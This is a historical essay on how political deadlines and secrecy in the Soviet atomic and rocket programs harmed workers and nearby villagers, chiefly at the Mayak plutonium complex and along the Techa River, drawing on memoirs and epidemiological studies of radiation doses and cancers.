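# Safety costs of deadline-driven Soviet weapons and space programs

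## Who ran the Soviet bomb, missile and space programs, and who set their deadlines?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In 1957 it launched the first intercontinental missile and the first satellite, and in April 1961 the first person to reach orbit. The country had lost more than twenty million people in the Second World War, and its engineers worked in secret, often to dates that politicians had chosen. The pace damaged the health of some people who worked on these programs or lived near their sites, and it killed others, including cosmonauts. Workers at Mayak, the first Soviet plutonium complex, in the southern Urals, took heavy doses of radiation. Mayak's managers put radioactive waste into a river that villagers drank from, and in 1957 a waste tank at the plant exploded. In October 1960 the first R-16, a new intercontinental missile, blew up on its launch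 pad with soldiers and engineers around it.

Haste is an obvious possible cause of the Soviet programs' safety failures, but so are the country's poverty and the technology itself, since plutonium plants and large rockets were new and dangerous everywhere. To judge how much haste mattered, we need to know who set the deadlines and whether anyone with a reason to go slower could overrule them.

### Catching up with the United States

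Until August 1945 the Soviet bomb project was small. In April 1944, Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow, where the physicist Igor Kurchatov directed the research, employed 74 people, only 25 of them scientists (Cochran, Norris and Bukharin, 1995, *Making the Russian Bomb from Stalin to Yeltsin*). The worst shortage was of uranium. Donkeys carried the ore down mountain paths in Central Asia. Kurchatov wanted 200 tonnes of the pure metal for two reactors and started with 700 grams of powder left over from before the war, according to the historian and biologist Zhores Medvedev in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*.

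Stalin had known about the American project for years from his spies, but he gave his own scientists little support until Hiroshima changed his mind. On 17 or 18 August 1945 he called Kurchatov and Boris Vannikov, the commissar of munitions, to the Kremlin and told them, "Provide us with atomic weapons in the shortest possible time." The quotation is secondhand, and Cochran and colleagues note that no record survives of his immediate reaction to the bombing. But he signed the order creating a crash program within three days of the meeting, so the gist is probably right.

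American bombers could reach Soviet cities from bases in Europe and Asia, but the Soviet Union had no bases near the United States and needed a long-range missile to make up for that. Its first, the R-7, launched Sputnik in October 1957 and persuaded much of the world that the Soviet Union was ahead. But the R-7 was a poor weapon because it burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which boils away. *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000) reports that crews needed eight to ten hours at best to fuel it. The Ministry of Defense had hoped for about fifty launch pads but gave up the idea because of the cost. In August 1956, the leadership had already decided to speed up work on missiles whose propellants could stay in the tanks. Soviet leaders knew, even at the height of their public triumph in space, that they still lacked a practical missile force that could hit America.

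### The bomb: one line of command, with Stalin at the top

The order of 20 August 1945 came from the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), the wartime cabinet that Stalin chaired. The order set up a nine-man Special Committee to supervise all atomic energy work, from prospecting for uranium to building the bomb. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, chaired it. A new agency under the committee, the First Main Directorate, ran the institutes, mines and factories day to day. Vannikov headed the Directorate and also sat on the committee. Avraami Zavenyagin, a police general and metallurgist, was deputy to both Beria and Vannikov.

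According to a Wilson Center history, the Special Committee formally belonged to the government but in practice answered only to Stalin. He signed all final decisions himself, even seemingly trivial ones. Medvedev argues that this helped the program because no ministry would refuse a request he had signed. Beria brought in labor from the prison camps. By the end of 1947, the camp that supplied builders for Mayak held 20,376 prisoners.

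These men were appointed to get results quickly, and they alone were also responsible for safety at the plants. In point 11 of the 1945 order, Stalin forbade any outside organization or individual to interfere in the directorate's work, or even to ask for information about it, without special permission from the Soviet State Defense Committee. All records were to go to the Special Committee. Point 11 removed nearly all accountability, which here means the power of someone outside a program to learn of a danger, stop the work or impose a penalty. A health inspector or a local official had no right to know what the plant was. A Technical Council of physicists, chemists and engineers advised the committee, but neither body included a physician. When Mayak's first reactor failed in January 1949, the men responsible for delivering plutonium to Stalin also decided how much radiation exposure to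 accept for the repair.

In June 1946, *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946) set out the plan for the bureau that would design the bomb. Stalin, who signed it, allowed the builders to start without an approved design or cost estimate. Four of the bureau's ten laboratories were urgent, and the other six could wait until 1947, including Laboratory No. 10, "for prevention of accidents." That delay is weaker evidence of priorities than the permission to build without an approved design, because the physics and metallurgy laboratories could also wait, and a design bureau with no explosives yet has few accidents to prevent.

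Stalin died in March 1953, and in June his successors abolished the Special Committee at the same meeting where they arrested Beria. They moved the nuclear work to a new ministry, named the Ministry of Medium Machine Building to hide its purpose. Yefim Slavsky, who had been chief engineer of the failed Mayak reactor in 1949, headed the ministry from 1957 to 1986. Much like the directorate before it, the ministry owned the plants, set their output and was responsible for their safety.

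### Rockets: designers, officers and the State Commission

More authorities controlled the missile program. For two years after Stalin's death, the ministry that ran the bomb program also oversaw missiles. In April 1955 the government moved missiles to a separate committee, which became the Military-Industrial Commission in 1957. By the end of the decade, no weapons or space project could start without the commission chairman's signature. Nikita Khrushchev, by then the undisputed leader, ranked above the commission and decided weapons policy himself.

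Design bureaus did the engineering, each under a chief designer whose standing depended on winning projects. Sergei Korolev's bureau built the R-7 and the early spacecraft. Its main rival in missiles, Mikhail Yangel's bureau, specialized in the storable propellants the army wanted and later produced the R-16. The customer was the military, which dealt with the bureaus at first through the artillery and from December 1959 through a new service, the Strategic Missile Forces, under Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin. Officers of this service also launched the rockets, including those that carried satellites and cosmonauts.

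The government appointed a State Commission for each new missile or spacecraft, a temporary body that ran the tests and decided when to launch. Siddiqi lists the members of one formed in 1956 to test a medium-range missile, the R-5M, with a live nuclear warhead. A manager from the bomb program chaired it. The other members were two nuclear weapons specialists, five officers, two officials of the ministry that oversaw missile production, and six chief designers, including Korolev. All sixteen came from organizations that had built the missile or its warhead, supervised the builders, or ordered the weapon, so none could claim to be a disinterested judge of whether it was ready.

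The commission overseeing the R-5M still took its time, because everyone on it worried that the rocket might drop an atomic explosion on Soviet soil. Korolev's engineers flew the missile as many as seventeen times in the first half of 1955, and when two of the missiles left their course, a special system shut down the engines. Four more launches followed in January 1956 before anyone put a live bomb on top. The risk was greater when only the launch crew was in danger, or when the customer was impatient. Nedelin was the commander who needed the missiles, and he also chaired several State Commissions, including the one for Vostok, the first piloted spacecraft. Korolev respected him as a man who insisted on both quality and delivery dates. When the two conflicted, Nedelin had to choose between them as both customer and chairman.

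### Decrees, anniversaries and orders from above

A political deadline here means a date set for reasons other than technical readiness. Soviet programs had three kinds, which pressured engineers in different ways.

The most formal deadline was the date in a government decree. In June 1946 the USSR Council of Ministers ordered a plutonium bomb ready for ground tests by 1 January 1948 and a uranium bomb five months later. No Soviet reactor had run yet (the first experimental one started on 25 December 1946), so nobody could have worked out the date from the rate at which plutonium would arrive. The plutonium bomb test took place on 29 August 1949, almost twenty months late. The deadline still governed the work, because Kurchatov and the bureau's two heads had to report progress to the Special Committee every month. The timetable came from Kurchatov, the bomb's chief designer Yuli Khariton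 and three managers, whose proposals Stalin's ministers accepted. It is hard to tell now whether these men believed in it or offered what they thought Stalin would sign.

Deadlines tied to anniversaries could not be moved. A few days after the first Sputnik, Khrushchev asked Korolev whether he could launch another satellite by 7 November 1957, the fortieth anniversary of the revolution. Korolev offered to send up a dog. The official order followed on 12 October, which left less than four weeks. To meet the date, the engineers simplified the spacecraft. They took a dog container intended for a smaller research rocket, put it under a copy of the first Sputnik, and left both attached to the booster's final stage. Sputnik 2 went up on 3 November. Nobody had planned to bring the dog, Laika, back. She died when the cabin overheated, partly because the temperature control system did not work properly.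 Three years later, the same holiday was a target date for the R-16.

A superior could also demand speed without setting a date, as Stalin did in August 1945 when he called for results in "the shortest possible time." Such demands were in some ways the hardest to satisfy. Without a date, an engineer could not show that he was on schedule, and any pause for checking was a delay he might have to explain.

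The leader's requests, anniversaries and decrees could all shape the same deadline. Sputnik 2 began with a question from Khrushchev, was timed for an anniversary and was ordered by decree within days. Korolev himself made the task harder by adding a dog as a passenger. Some of the pressure came from chief designers, because an ambitious promise to the leader was a good way to get money and permission.

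### Closed cities and secret names

The bomb's factories and laboratories stood in closed cities, which were surrounded by guarded fences and left off public maps. People needed a pass to enter or leave. Mayak's town, some ten kilometers from the reactor and chemical plant, was called Chelyabinsk-40, as if it were a postal district of the city of Chelyabinsk. The plant itself was called Combine No. 817, and the interior ministry, which built it, called the site Construction 859. The bureau that designed the bomb had its own town, later called Arzamas-16. Even in top-secret papers, the government called the bomb a "jet engine", which used "heavy" fuel in the plutonium version and "light" fuel in the uranium version.

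The rules were hardest on people who had seen a site and were no longer needed there. Medvedev cites a December 1948 order under which the interior ministry sent 2,000 prisoners released from construction work at Arzamas-16 to a special camp in the Magadan region, in the far northeast. Something similar happened at Mayak, where I. P. Samokhvalov, arrested at fifteen, helped build the plant as a prisoner and was then freed. In September 1949 guards loaded him and other freed prisoners into cattle wagons bound for the Pacific coast, and a steamer took them on to Magadan, where he went to work in a mine. Soldiers who had worked on the site went the same way, some with wives and small children. The state was in effect punishing these people for knowing where the sites were, and it was even less willing to tell the villages downstream what was in their water.

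Secrecy worked differently in the space program. The government wanted the world to admire the results, so it publicized successes but kept the designers' identities secret. After Sputnik, Korolev's name disappeared from new histories of rocketry, newspapers called him only the Chief Designer, and he wrote in *Pravda* as "Professor K. Sergeyev." Khrushchev said this was to protect the designers. Siddiqi writes that standing rules kept Soviet reports on space from mentioning future plans, failures, living engineers or the role of the military. Under such rules, an accident at the launch site could go unreported for decades.

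### How to read the radiation figures

Much of the harm at Mayak came from radiation, which is measured in two kinds of unit. One kind measures the amount of radioactive material. A becquerel is one atomic decay per second, a tiny amount, and a curie is 37 billion becquerels. These units can measure a spill or a discharge into a river, but not how badly it hurt anyone, since that depends on who came near the material or swallowed it, and how long they were exposed.

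The other kind measures dose. The gray measures the energy that radiation leaves in each kilogram of the body, and the sievert adjusts this for how damaging the type of radiation is. Older Soviet records use the roentgen and the rem. For gamma rays, one gray equals one sievert, and 100 roentgens or 100 rem is roughly one sievert. A chest X-ray gives about 0.1 millisievert, so one sievert is about ten thousand chest X-rays. Anyone who receives one sievert within a few hours may fall ill with radiation sickness.

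The effects of smaller doses, or of the same dose spread over years, may appear only much later, as cancer. Researchers then compare disease rates in people with different doses and express the result as an excess relative risk, the proportional rise in the rate for a given dose. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 workers would die of some cancer without any exposure, each worker received 0.4 gray, and the excess relative risk is 0.5 per gray. The rate then rises by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 20%, so 240 workers die of it instead of 200. Nobody can tell which 40 of them the radiation killed, so deaths from a contaminated river or workshop, unlike those from an explosion, are nearly always estimated rather than counted.

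## How did the hurry to make plutonium harm Mayak's workers?

Mayak's first reactor started up in June 1948, more than five months after the government's deadline for a finished plutonium bomb. It was a stack of graphite with 1,124 aluminum tubes running down through it. The tubes held about 40,000 slugs (small uranium cylinders in thin aluminum jackets) weighing some 150 tonnes in total. The graphite slowed the neutrons from the uranium, which kept the chain reaction going and turned a little of the uranium into plutonium. Water flowing through the tubes cooled the slugs. After some months, the operators were to drop the slugs from the bottom of the tubes into a pool, leave them there for several weeks while the short-lived radioactivity died away, and send them to a chemical plant that would extract the plutonium.

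Nobody in the Soviet Union had run a plant like Mayak before. To save time, the program's leaders built it around processes tested only on an experimental scale, and left the staff to work out the rest while producing plutonium. *The Formation of the Atomic Industry in the Urals* (Bochkareva, 2020) describes how a failure released radioactive material into the air and the building as the operators brought the reactor to full power. Beria pressed for results, and Kurchatov decided to prepare a restart before his staff had finished cleaning up. The second run, two weeks later, soon led to another breakdown. This time the crews repaired the reactor while it was running, because a shutdown might have put them behind schedule. N. S. Burdakov, an engineer on the project, later wrote that they got plutonium "at any cost" in those days, and that modern standards would rule out working this way.

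A worse problem was that the aluminum tubes corroded. Nobody had tested how aluminum would hold up over months of heat, water and intense radiation. Tubes leaked throughout the reactor and soaked the graphite, which had to be dry to work. On 20 January 1949 the operators shut the reactor down.

### Saving the uranium

Medvedev explains that the managers could empty the reactor in two ways. The safe way, which the designers had intended, was to let the slugs fall into the pool. But the fall could damage their thin jackets, and damaged slugs could not go back into the reactor. Nobody could calculate whether the slugs already held enough plutonium for even one bomb, and there was too little fresh uranium for a second load. At its 1948 output, the main Soviet mining combine would have needed about three years to supply 150 tonnes of uranium metal. Most of the first load had come from captured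 German stocks and from mines in Germany and Czechoslovakia.

The other way was to draw the slugs up through the top of the tubes with suction devices, into the hall above the reactor. Workers would then pick out the undamaged ones by hand and reload them once an aircraft factory had made new tubes with a protective coating. After months in the reactor, the slugs were hotter than boiling water and gave off intense gamma radiation. A. K. Kruglov, who worked at Mayak at the time, wrote that nobody could remove them without irradiating the workers. He described it as a choice between saving the people and saving the uranium.

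Beria, Vannikov, Zavenyagin and Kurchatov chose to save the uranium. For 39 days, crews worked around the clock in six-hour shifts to remove 39,000 slugs, and someone had to inspect each one. Kurchatov went in first and sorted slugs himself, because only he had experience telling bad ones from good. Slavsky, the reactor's chief engineer, recalled that Kurchatov understood the danger but the others "simply didn't know anything" about it. If Slavsky was right, at least one of the men giving the orders knew of a danger that the crews were unaware of.

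No one knows how many people took part or what doses they received. Slavsky wrote that all the male staff took part, "including thousands of prisoners." Bochkareva writes that all the men of the reactor plant worked continuously for several days and nearly all took very high doses, but does not mention prisoners. *Deterministic Effects from Occupational Exposures to Ionizing Radiation* (Wald, Azizova and colleagues, 2003), a joint American and Russian medical report, says that Mayak did not routinely use prison or military labor because the work was so sensitive. That does not rule out using prisoners in an emergency, and Slavsky was there, so his account probably deserves more weight on this point, even though it comes from memoirs published only in 1997. Medvedev goes beyond the evidence when he writes that the victims undoubtedly outnumbered those of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, since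 he also says that their number is unknown.

The repair injured some of the leaders too. Boris Nikitin, the chemist who ran the radiochemical plant, helped sort the slugs, developed radiation sickness and died of it in 1952, at 46. Medvedev also blames the repair for Kurchatov's decline and his death in 1960, at 57. This link is harder to judge because there is no record of how long Kurchatov spent in the hall. One of his film badges, in the town's museum, recorded 42 roentgens in one day, more than the annual limit.

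### Reactor, acid and dust

At the reactor, the main danger was gamma radiation, which penetrates the body from outside. Repair crews were exposed to the most, and there were so few of them that nearly everyone at the reactor took a turn at repairs. In 1949, according to Bochkareva, a third of the reactor's staff received 0.6 sievert, twice the annual limit, and a fifth received more than 1.5 sieverts.

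At the radiochemical plant, which opened in December 1948, workers dissolved the slugs in nitric acid and separated the plutonium from the uranium and the radioactive waste, much of which ended up in the Techa River. The designers knew this would be dangerous and planned for operators to run everything by remote control. But chemists had developed the process with minute amounts of plutonium, and the chemistry was different in the plant's intensely radioactive solutions. Equipment corroded and leaked, and people had to work close to it. V. N. Doshchenko, one of Mayak's first doctors, recalled that a worker often received one or two years' radiation allowance in a single shift.

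In 1950 and 1951, 85% of the radiochemical staff went over the annual radiation limit. Doctors found changes in the blood-forming system in 451 of 1,119 workers and put 131 people in the hospital. The 600 workers they followed received an average dose of 1.4 sieverts in 1950 and 1.9 in 1951. Medvedev gives a lower average for 1951, 1.13 sieverts, perhaps because his figure covers the whole plant and not only the workers the doctors followed.

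The third plant turned the plutonium into metal and shaped it for the bomb, and the main hazard there was plutonium dust. Plutonium's alpha particles cannot get through skin, but inhaled plutonium can stay in the lungs, liver and bones for life, and the particles badly damage the tissue right next to it. When the first batch arrived in February 1949, the plant occupied makeshift barracks with no showers and no radiation monitoring. People did most of the work by hand, some of it in simple plexiglass boxes or under fume hoods. The chemist L. P. Sokhina recalled air contamination tens or hundreds of thousands of times above later norms. Film badges could not detect inhaled plutonium because they record only radiation from outside the body. Medvedev says that respirators arrived in 1952, but *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* (Deltour, Tretyakov and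 colleagues, 2015) describes workers as having none through 1958.

Some of these workers developed plutonium pneumosclerosis, lung scarring that causes shortness of breath. Wald and colleagues count 121 cases, 56 of them women. By the time of their report, 78% of the patients had died, compared with 47% of 139 plutonium workers without the disease. When the researchers divided the patients into four groups by lung dose, each step up in dose group was associated with 4.7 fewer years of life, though they had not yet adjusted for smoking.

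Deltour and colleagues put the average external dose across the three plants at about 200 milligrays a year or more until 1953, far above that at Hanford, the American plutonium plant. It then fell gradually and did not exceed 5 milligrays a year in the two decades before their study. Some people accumulated as much as 10 grays over their working lives, a dose that would kill if received all at once. Estimates by Sokolnikov, Preston and colleagues (2015), in *Radiation Effects on Mortality from Solid Cancers*, show that a worker's dose depended most on when he or she started. The plutonium column covers only workers who gave urine samples.

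| Started work | Workers | Average external dose over career (milligrays) | Average liver dose from plutonium (milligrays) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1948–53 | 9,213 | 690 | 685 |
| 1954–58 | 4,221 | 349 | 168 |
| 1959–63 | 4,378 | 162 | 91 |
| 1964–72 | 3,675 | 88 | 35 |
| 1973–82 | 4,270 | 59 | 15 |

These estimates cast doubt on Wald and colleagues' older claim that at least 8,000 workers each accumulated between 1 and 10 grays of external radiation in the first decade. Multiplying the number of workers in each of the first two rows by their average dose gives a total of about 7,800 grays, but 8,000 workers with at least 1 gray each would have received at least 8,000 grays. The older figure may rest on badge readings, which tend to be higher than the doses to internal organs.

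### Limits and ways around them

Soviet officials knew enough about radiation to limit workers' exposure. In a foreword to *Analysis of Chronic Radiation Sickness Cases* (Kossenko, Akleyev and colleagues, 1994), the American physician Glen Reeves gives the annual limits as 0.6 sievert in 1946, 0.3 in 1948 and 0.15 in 1953. The 1948 limit had an exception for accidents, when a worker could receive 0.25 sievert in fifteen minutes or one sievert in a year. Breakdowns were constant at Mayak, so the exception must have covered a good deal of ordinary work.

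People also evaded the limits. Russian scientists told Reeves off the record that they had sometimes left their dosimeters at home when they expected a high dose. Some kept two sets of records, an accurate one for themselves and another for the safety staff. Reeves also heard of "administrative" doses, where someone wrote down a figure at or just under the limit instead of the real dose. These are anecdotes, but they matter for every later study, because under-recorded doses make the harm per gray look too high.

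Burdakov could not remember anyone at the reactor refusing to work in high radiation, and said that managers had to hold people back. Bochkareva attributes this to devotion to the task, which no doubt explains much of it. But many workers could not have known what they were agreeing to, because the authorities kept radiation badge results secret until about 1954 and medical staff out of the main workshops until the end of 1952.

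Managers most clearly traded safety for speed when they cut changing rooms from the building plans in the early years. Scientists had recommended these rooms so that workers could wash and check themselves for contamination after a shift, but the managers cited pressure from above to put everything into getting plutonium. People worked in their own clothes and ate at a snack bar inside a production building, so they swallowed radioactive material with their food. The managers had good advice and needed only ordinary plumbing to follow it, so the novelty of the technology does not explain their decision.

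The radiation limits hardly applied to prisoners and soldiers. Medvedev reports that prisoners had no dosimeters and that statistics on radiation injuries among prisoners and soldier-builders are missing. A. K. Guskova, one of the first doctors at Mayak, recounts that in 1951 she and a colleague treated 13 prisoners who had dug a trench in contaminated soil beside the radiochemical plant. Three had acute radiation sickness, and one of those three had received a fatal dose. There is no way to tell how many similar cases never reached a doctor. The state also sent freed prisoners and discharged soldiers to the far northeast, which scattered the people later researchers would have needed to find.

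### The accident of 2 January 1958

If enough plutonium or enriched uranium collects in one vessel, a chain reaction can start by itself. This is called a criticality accident. It usually does little damage to equipment, but the burst of neutrons and gamma rays can kill anyone standing close. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) lists seven at Mayak between 1953 and 1968.

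Whether a solution can sustain a chain reaction depends on its shape as well as its quantity. Neutrons escape more easily from a narrow bottle or a shallow layer of liquid than from a rounder, deeper mass of the same liquid, so fewer remain to split other atoms. Late in 1957, after two accidents, Mayak set up an experiment to measure the point at which solutions of highly enriched uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Until then, its engineers had only calculated it.

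On the first working day after the New Year holiday, the team finished a measurement with a new steel tank, 75 centimeters across. Their instructions were to drain the tank completely through a tube into six-liter bottles, whose shape prevented a chain reaction. This was slow, and after filling some of the bottles, they judged that too little liquid remained to be dangerous. They took out the neutron source and its guide tube and unbolted the tank from its stand, and three of them lifted it to pour out the rest by hand.

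As three experimenters moved the tank, the shallow liquid changed shape, and their bodies reflected escaping neutrons back into it. They saw a flash, and the solution shot up to the ceiling, five meters away. The three each received about 60 grays and died within six days. A fourth experimenter, two and a half meters away, received about 6 grays. She survived acute radiation sickness but developed cataracts and went blind some years later.

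Production pressure had more to do with the conditions that made the experiment necessary than with the team's mistakes that day. Mayak used large vessels of unsafe shapes because they suited the volume of work, and relied on staff to keep the amount of fissile material in each one small. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone was hurrying the team. They had written instructions but skipped a tedious job, and they did not understand how much a change of shape could matter.

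Limits on the amount of fissile material in each vessel failed to prevent criticality accidents at Mayak in 1953 and 1957. In March 1953, workers were storing plutonium solution in vessels that were supposed to stay empty, and were ignoring the limit of 500 grams per vessel. An unrecorded transfer then put too much into one of them. The two operators had no training in criticality and did not realize what had happened, so they kept working. One had received a dose of about 10 grays and lost both legs. In April 1957, more than three kilograms of uranium built up unnoticed in a vessel where each batch was supposed to contain less than 800 grams. Two months earlier, the plant had replaced mechanical cleaning with a simple acid rinse, partly to cut downtime. One operator died, and the plant resumed the work within days.

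### Chronic radiation sickness

By early 1949 doctors at Mayak were diagnosing an illness, then unnamed, in workers who had low blood counts, slept badly, lost their appetite and had trouble concentrating. The doctors called it chronic radiation sickness, a diagnosis for people who had taken high doses over months or years, and found that patients improved when they moved away from the radiation. Azizova and Bannikova (2020), in *Registry for Chronic Radiation Sickness in a Cohort of Mayak PA Workers*, count 2,068 cases, 551 of them women. Of these patients, 97.9% had started at Mayak between 1948 and 1954. By the time of diagnosis, the patients' bone marrow had absorbed about one gray on average. Wald and colleagues give an older count of 1,828 chronic cases and also report 60 cases of acute radiation sickness, which is caused by a high dose received in a short time.

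Some of the chronic cases were probably other illnesses, since none of the symptoms is unique to radiation. The registry shows that the illness was more common at higher gamma doses, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because doctors took exposure into account when diagnosing it. Wald and colleagues describe a better check, in which a computer sorted workers into affected and unaffected groups using only clinical measurements, not their doses or jobs. These groups differed clearly in white blood cells and platelets, and more clearly than the doctors' groups did. So there was a real blood disorder, but the doctors' diagnoses did not match it exactly.

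### Cancer among 25,757 workers

In the 1980s, researchers at what is now the Southern Urals Biophysics Institute, in Mayak's town, began tracing everyone who had started work at the three plants or in two auxiliary departments between 1948 and 1982. They took the names from personnel files, which would not cover prison labor. The cohort included 25,757 people, about a quarter of them women. The researchers had recorded 12,438 deaths in the cohort by the end of 2008.

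The researchers compare workers with one another by radiation dose, because comparing them with other Russians would be misleading. Deltour and colleagues found that between 1998 and 2010, male workers died at about two-thirds of the national rate and female workers at about 60%. Mayak's workers had to be fit enough to work, and they had better pay and housing than most Russians. Deltour and colleagues also studied only people who still lived in the town, and a third of the workforce had left in the 1950s, some because of the severe working conditions.

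For cancers outside the organs where plutonium collects (the lungs, liver and bones), Sokolnikov and colleagues found an excess relative risk of 0.12 per gray of external radiation (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). Weighting each row of the table above by its deaths gives an average dose of roughly 0.43 gray among workers who died of any cause. At that dose, radiation would be responsible for about 90 of the 1,825 deaths from these cancers, with a plausible range of 25 to 150.

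Plutonium did more harm in the organs where it settled. Lung cancer killed 895 members of the cohort. Zöllner, Sokolnikov and Eidemüller (2015), in *Beyond Two-Stage Models for Lung Carcinogenesis in the Mayak Workers*, studied 8,604 men, 388 of whom died of it. Among men with plutonium measurements, the average lung dose was 0.12 gray, but among those who died of lung cancer it was 0.44 gray. Smoking complicates the comparison, because about three-quarters of the men smoked and the records show only whether a man had ever smoked, not how much. In the standard model, the risks from smoking and plutonium roughly multiplied each other until about age 60. Many of the deaths therefore had both causes, so it makes little sense to divide them into smoking deaths and plutonium deaths.

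*Incidence risk of hepatobiliary malignant neoplasms in the cohort of workers* (2024) cites an earlier estimate by Sokolnikov's group that the excess relative risk of liver cancer per gray of plutonium dose was 2.6 in men (interval 0.7 to 6.9) and 29 in women (9.8 to 95). The intervals do not overlap, though they are wide because the group had plutonium doses for only 26 of the 75 people who died of liver cancer.

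In a study published in August 2025, researchers found 13 cases of angiosarcoma of the liver among Mayak workers, mostly in women, according to Georgetown Lombardi Comprehensive Cancer Center's *Rate of Rare Liver Cancer High Among Russian Nuclear Workers* (2025). This cancer normally occurs in about one person in 100 million, so plutonium almost certainly caused most of the 13 cases. Because the war had left a shortage of men, women were more likely to work at the plant in its earliest and dirtiest years. Christopher Loffredo, one of the researchers, said that some handled plutonium with their bare hands.

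Higher doses explain why more women fell ill, but they do not by themselves explain a higher risk per gray, which already adjusts for dose. The dose estimates may be too low for the earliest workers, or the risk may rise faster at very high doses. Liver cancer is also about half as common in Russian women as in men, so the same number of extra cases is a larger proportional increase, which explains part of the gap. Loffredo does not rule out a biological difference.

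Researchers have also found more bone cancer at higher plutonium doses, as *The effects of chronic diseases on plutonium urinary excretion in former workers* notes.

All the plutonium risk estimates rest on incomplete and uncertain measurements. About 17,000 workers could have inhaled plutonium, but researchers have measurements for only about 8,000, according to Zhang, Preston and colleagues (2017), in *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*. Doctors seem to have tested some people because they were already ill, which would exaggerate the risk, so analysts usually ignore the first two years after a test. Even for tested workers, figures in *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* imply that the true lung dose from plutonium could easily be almost three times the estimate, or about a third of it. The typical error for external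 gamma doses is about 30%.

Adding more workers to the study does not fix this, because some errors are common to many workers at once, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If the model is wrong about how fast plutonium leaves the body, for example, thousands of doses shift in the same direction, and the usual confidence intervals come out too narrow. Since 2004, Russian privacy rules have also made it hard to trace people who move away, and researchers have lost track of about 23% of the cohort.

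### Why the doses fell

Conditions at the reactor had stabilized by the second half of 1952. According to Bochkareva, better processes and more experienced staff cut doses across Mayak by more than half in 1953 and 1954. A new radiochemical plant replaced the old one in 1959, and by about 1960 few workers exceeded the dose limits, which were by then much stricter.

Bochkareva attributes most of the early harm to ignorance and new technology. The later Soviet plutonium plants at Tomsk and Krasnoyarsk partly support her view. They opened in the 1950s, in the middle of the arms race, and she says they avoided overexposing their staff by drawing on Mayak's experience. This slightly overstates their safety, since McLaughlin and colleagues list four criticality accidents at Tomsk between 1961 and 1978. But routine doses did fall while the country was still making bombs as fast as it could.

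The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, but the average dose among the radiochemical workers whom doctors followed was higher in 1951 than in 1950, so the deadline for that bomb cannot explain all the harm. Rabl (2012) writes in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* that after the first success Moscow demanded more bombs and allowed less time to make them. Mayak's managers had missed their chance to stop and rebuild the plant after filling the most urgent order, though Moscow might never have allowed it.

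## Why was radioactive waste put into the Techa River, and whom did it harm?

After Mayak's radiochemical plant extracted the plutonium from the dissolved slugs, most of the radioactivity remained in the liquid. The designers planned to keep the most radioactive waste in closed, water-cooled tanks. They expected a treatment works to clean the less radioactive waste until it carried no more than three curies a day, and their 1947 design sent part of it into the Techa, a small river that starts at the lakes beside the plant.

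The plant far exceeded that limit. From March 1950 to November 1951 it released an average of 4,300 curies a day into the river, and on some days 100,000, according to Soyfer, Degteva and colleagues in *Radiation Accidents in the Southern Urals (1949–1967) and Their Consequences*. About 28,000 people lived in villages along the Techa, and many of them relied on the river as their main source of drinking water.

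### How the waste got into the river

Part of the problem was that the designers had not planned for some of the waste. According to Kuznetsov (2025) in *A Classified Illness and the Struggle for Life*, a history based largely on Mayak's archive, a commission under the physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov traced most of the excess waste in the autumn of 1951 to liquid that had drained from the plant's equipment or been used to wash it. Between 1950 and 1952 Mayak also started up three more graphite reactors and a heavy-water reactor, which increased the load on the radiochemical plant. Construction of a second radiochemical plant began only in 1953.

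The tanks were a separate source. They overflowed, leaked and corroded, and the cooling water carried some of their contents into the Techa. Nobody at Mayak established this until the autumn of 1951. *Reevaluation of Waterborne Releases of Radioactive Materials from the Mayak Production Association* (Degteva, Shagina and colleagues, 2012), the most recent reconstruction, puts the total release at 114 petabecquerels, or about 3.1 million curies, and attributes about half of it to accidents in late 1951. The older total was 2.75 million curies. The timing of these accidents is a little puzzling, because Kuznetsov writes that Mayak stopped sending the tanks' cooling water to the river in mid-1951. But he also describes a later leak that reached the river in the cooling water, so the change was probably incomplete.

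Mayak discharged 76 million cubic meters of wastewater between 1949 and 1956, far more than anyone could have stored in tanks, but managers could have spared the villages on the Techa most of their exposure by using Lake Karachay two years sooner. The lake was 400 meters from the radiochemical plant and had no outlet, so no villages were downstream of it. After Mayak began sending the waste there, the radioactivity of the river water fell to a twentieth of its earlier level by January 1952. The lake turned out to be a bad place for the waste too, but its availability weakens Utkin's (2016) argument that no other way of handling such volumes existed at the time.

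Officials suspected a problem early. On 21 April 1950 Avetik Burnazyan, the deputy health minister in charge of radiation safety, told Mayak's medical chief to watch the river closely, especially during the spring flood. A first report was due in Moscow by 5 May. Yet the outfall had neither a flow meter nor a radiation meter until July 1951, so for about sixteen of the 21 worst months nobody measured the discharge where it entered the river. Kuznetsov blames the secrecy rules for the lack of meters.

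In May 1951 a technical council in Moscow finally discussed the waste. Its members opposed dumping it on the ground near the plant, even temporarily, and resolved that Mayak must clean the waste before releasing it. No cleaning method had got beyond laboratory tests, so the waste kept flowing into the Techa.

### Metlino, 7 km downstream

Metlino was a village of 1,200 people beside a pond that the river ran through. The current slowed there, and clay and sand carrying radioactive material sank to the bottom. Of the 2.75 million curies in the older estimate, 2.37 million settled in this pond and the one just above it.

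Mayak's laboratory found the contaminated silt in May and June 1951. That summer, surveyors measured 5 roentgens an hour at spots on the riverbank and 3.5 in household plots near the water (Cochran, Norris and Suokko, 1993, *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia*). At the riverbank spots, a person would have received a dose of about one sievert in twenty hours.

The level of contamination in the rest of the village is less clear. Cochran and colleagues give 10 to 15 microroentgens an hour for the streets, which is ordinary background, while Soyfer and colleagues give 10 to 15 milliroentgens, a thousand times more. The higher rate would add up to roughly 100 roentgens a year. The estimated average total dose in Metlino was 1.4 sieverts, so the higher rate, if correct, could not have lasted long.

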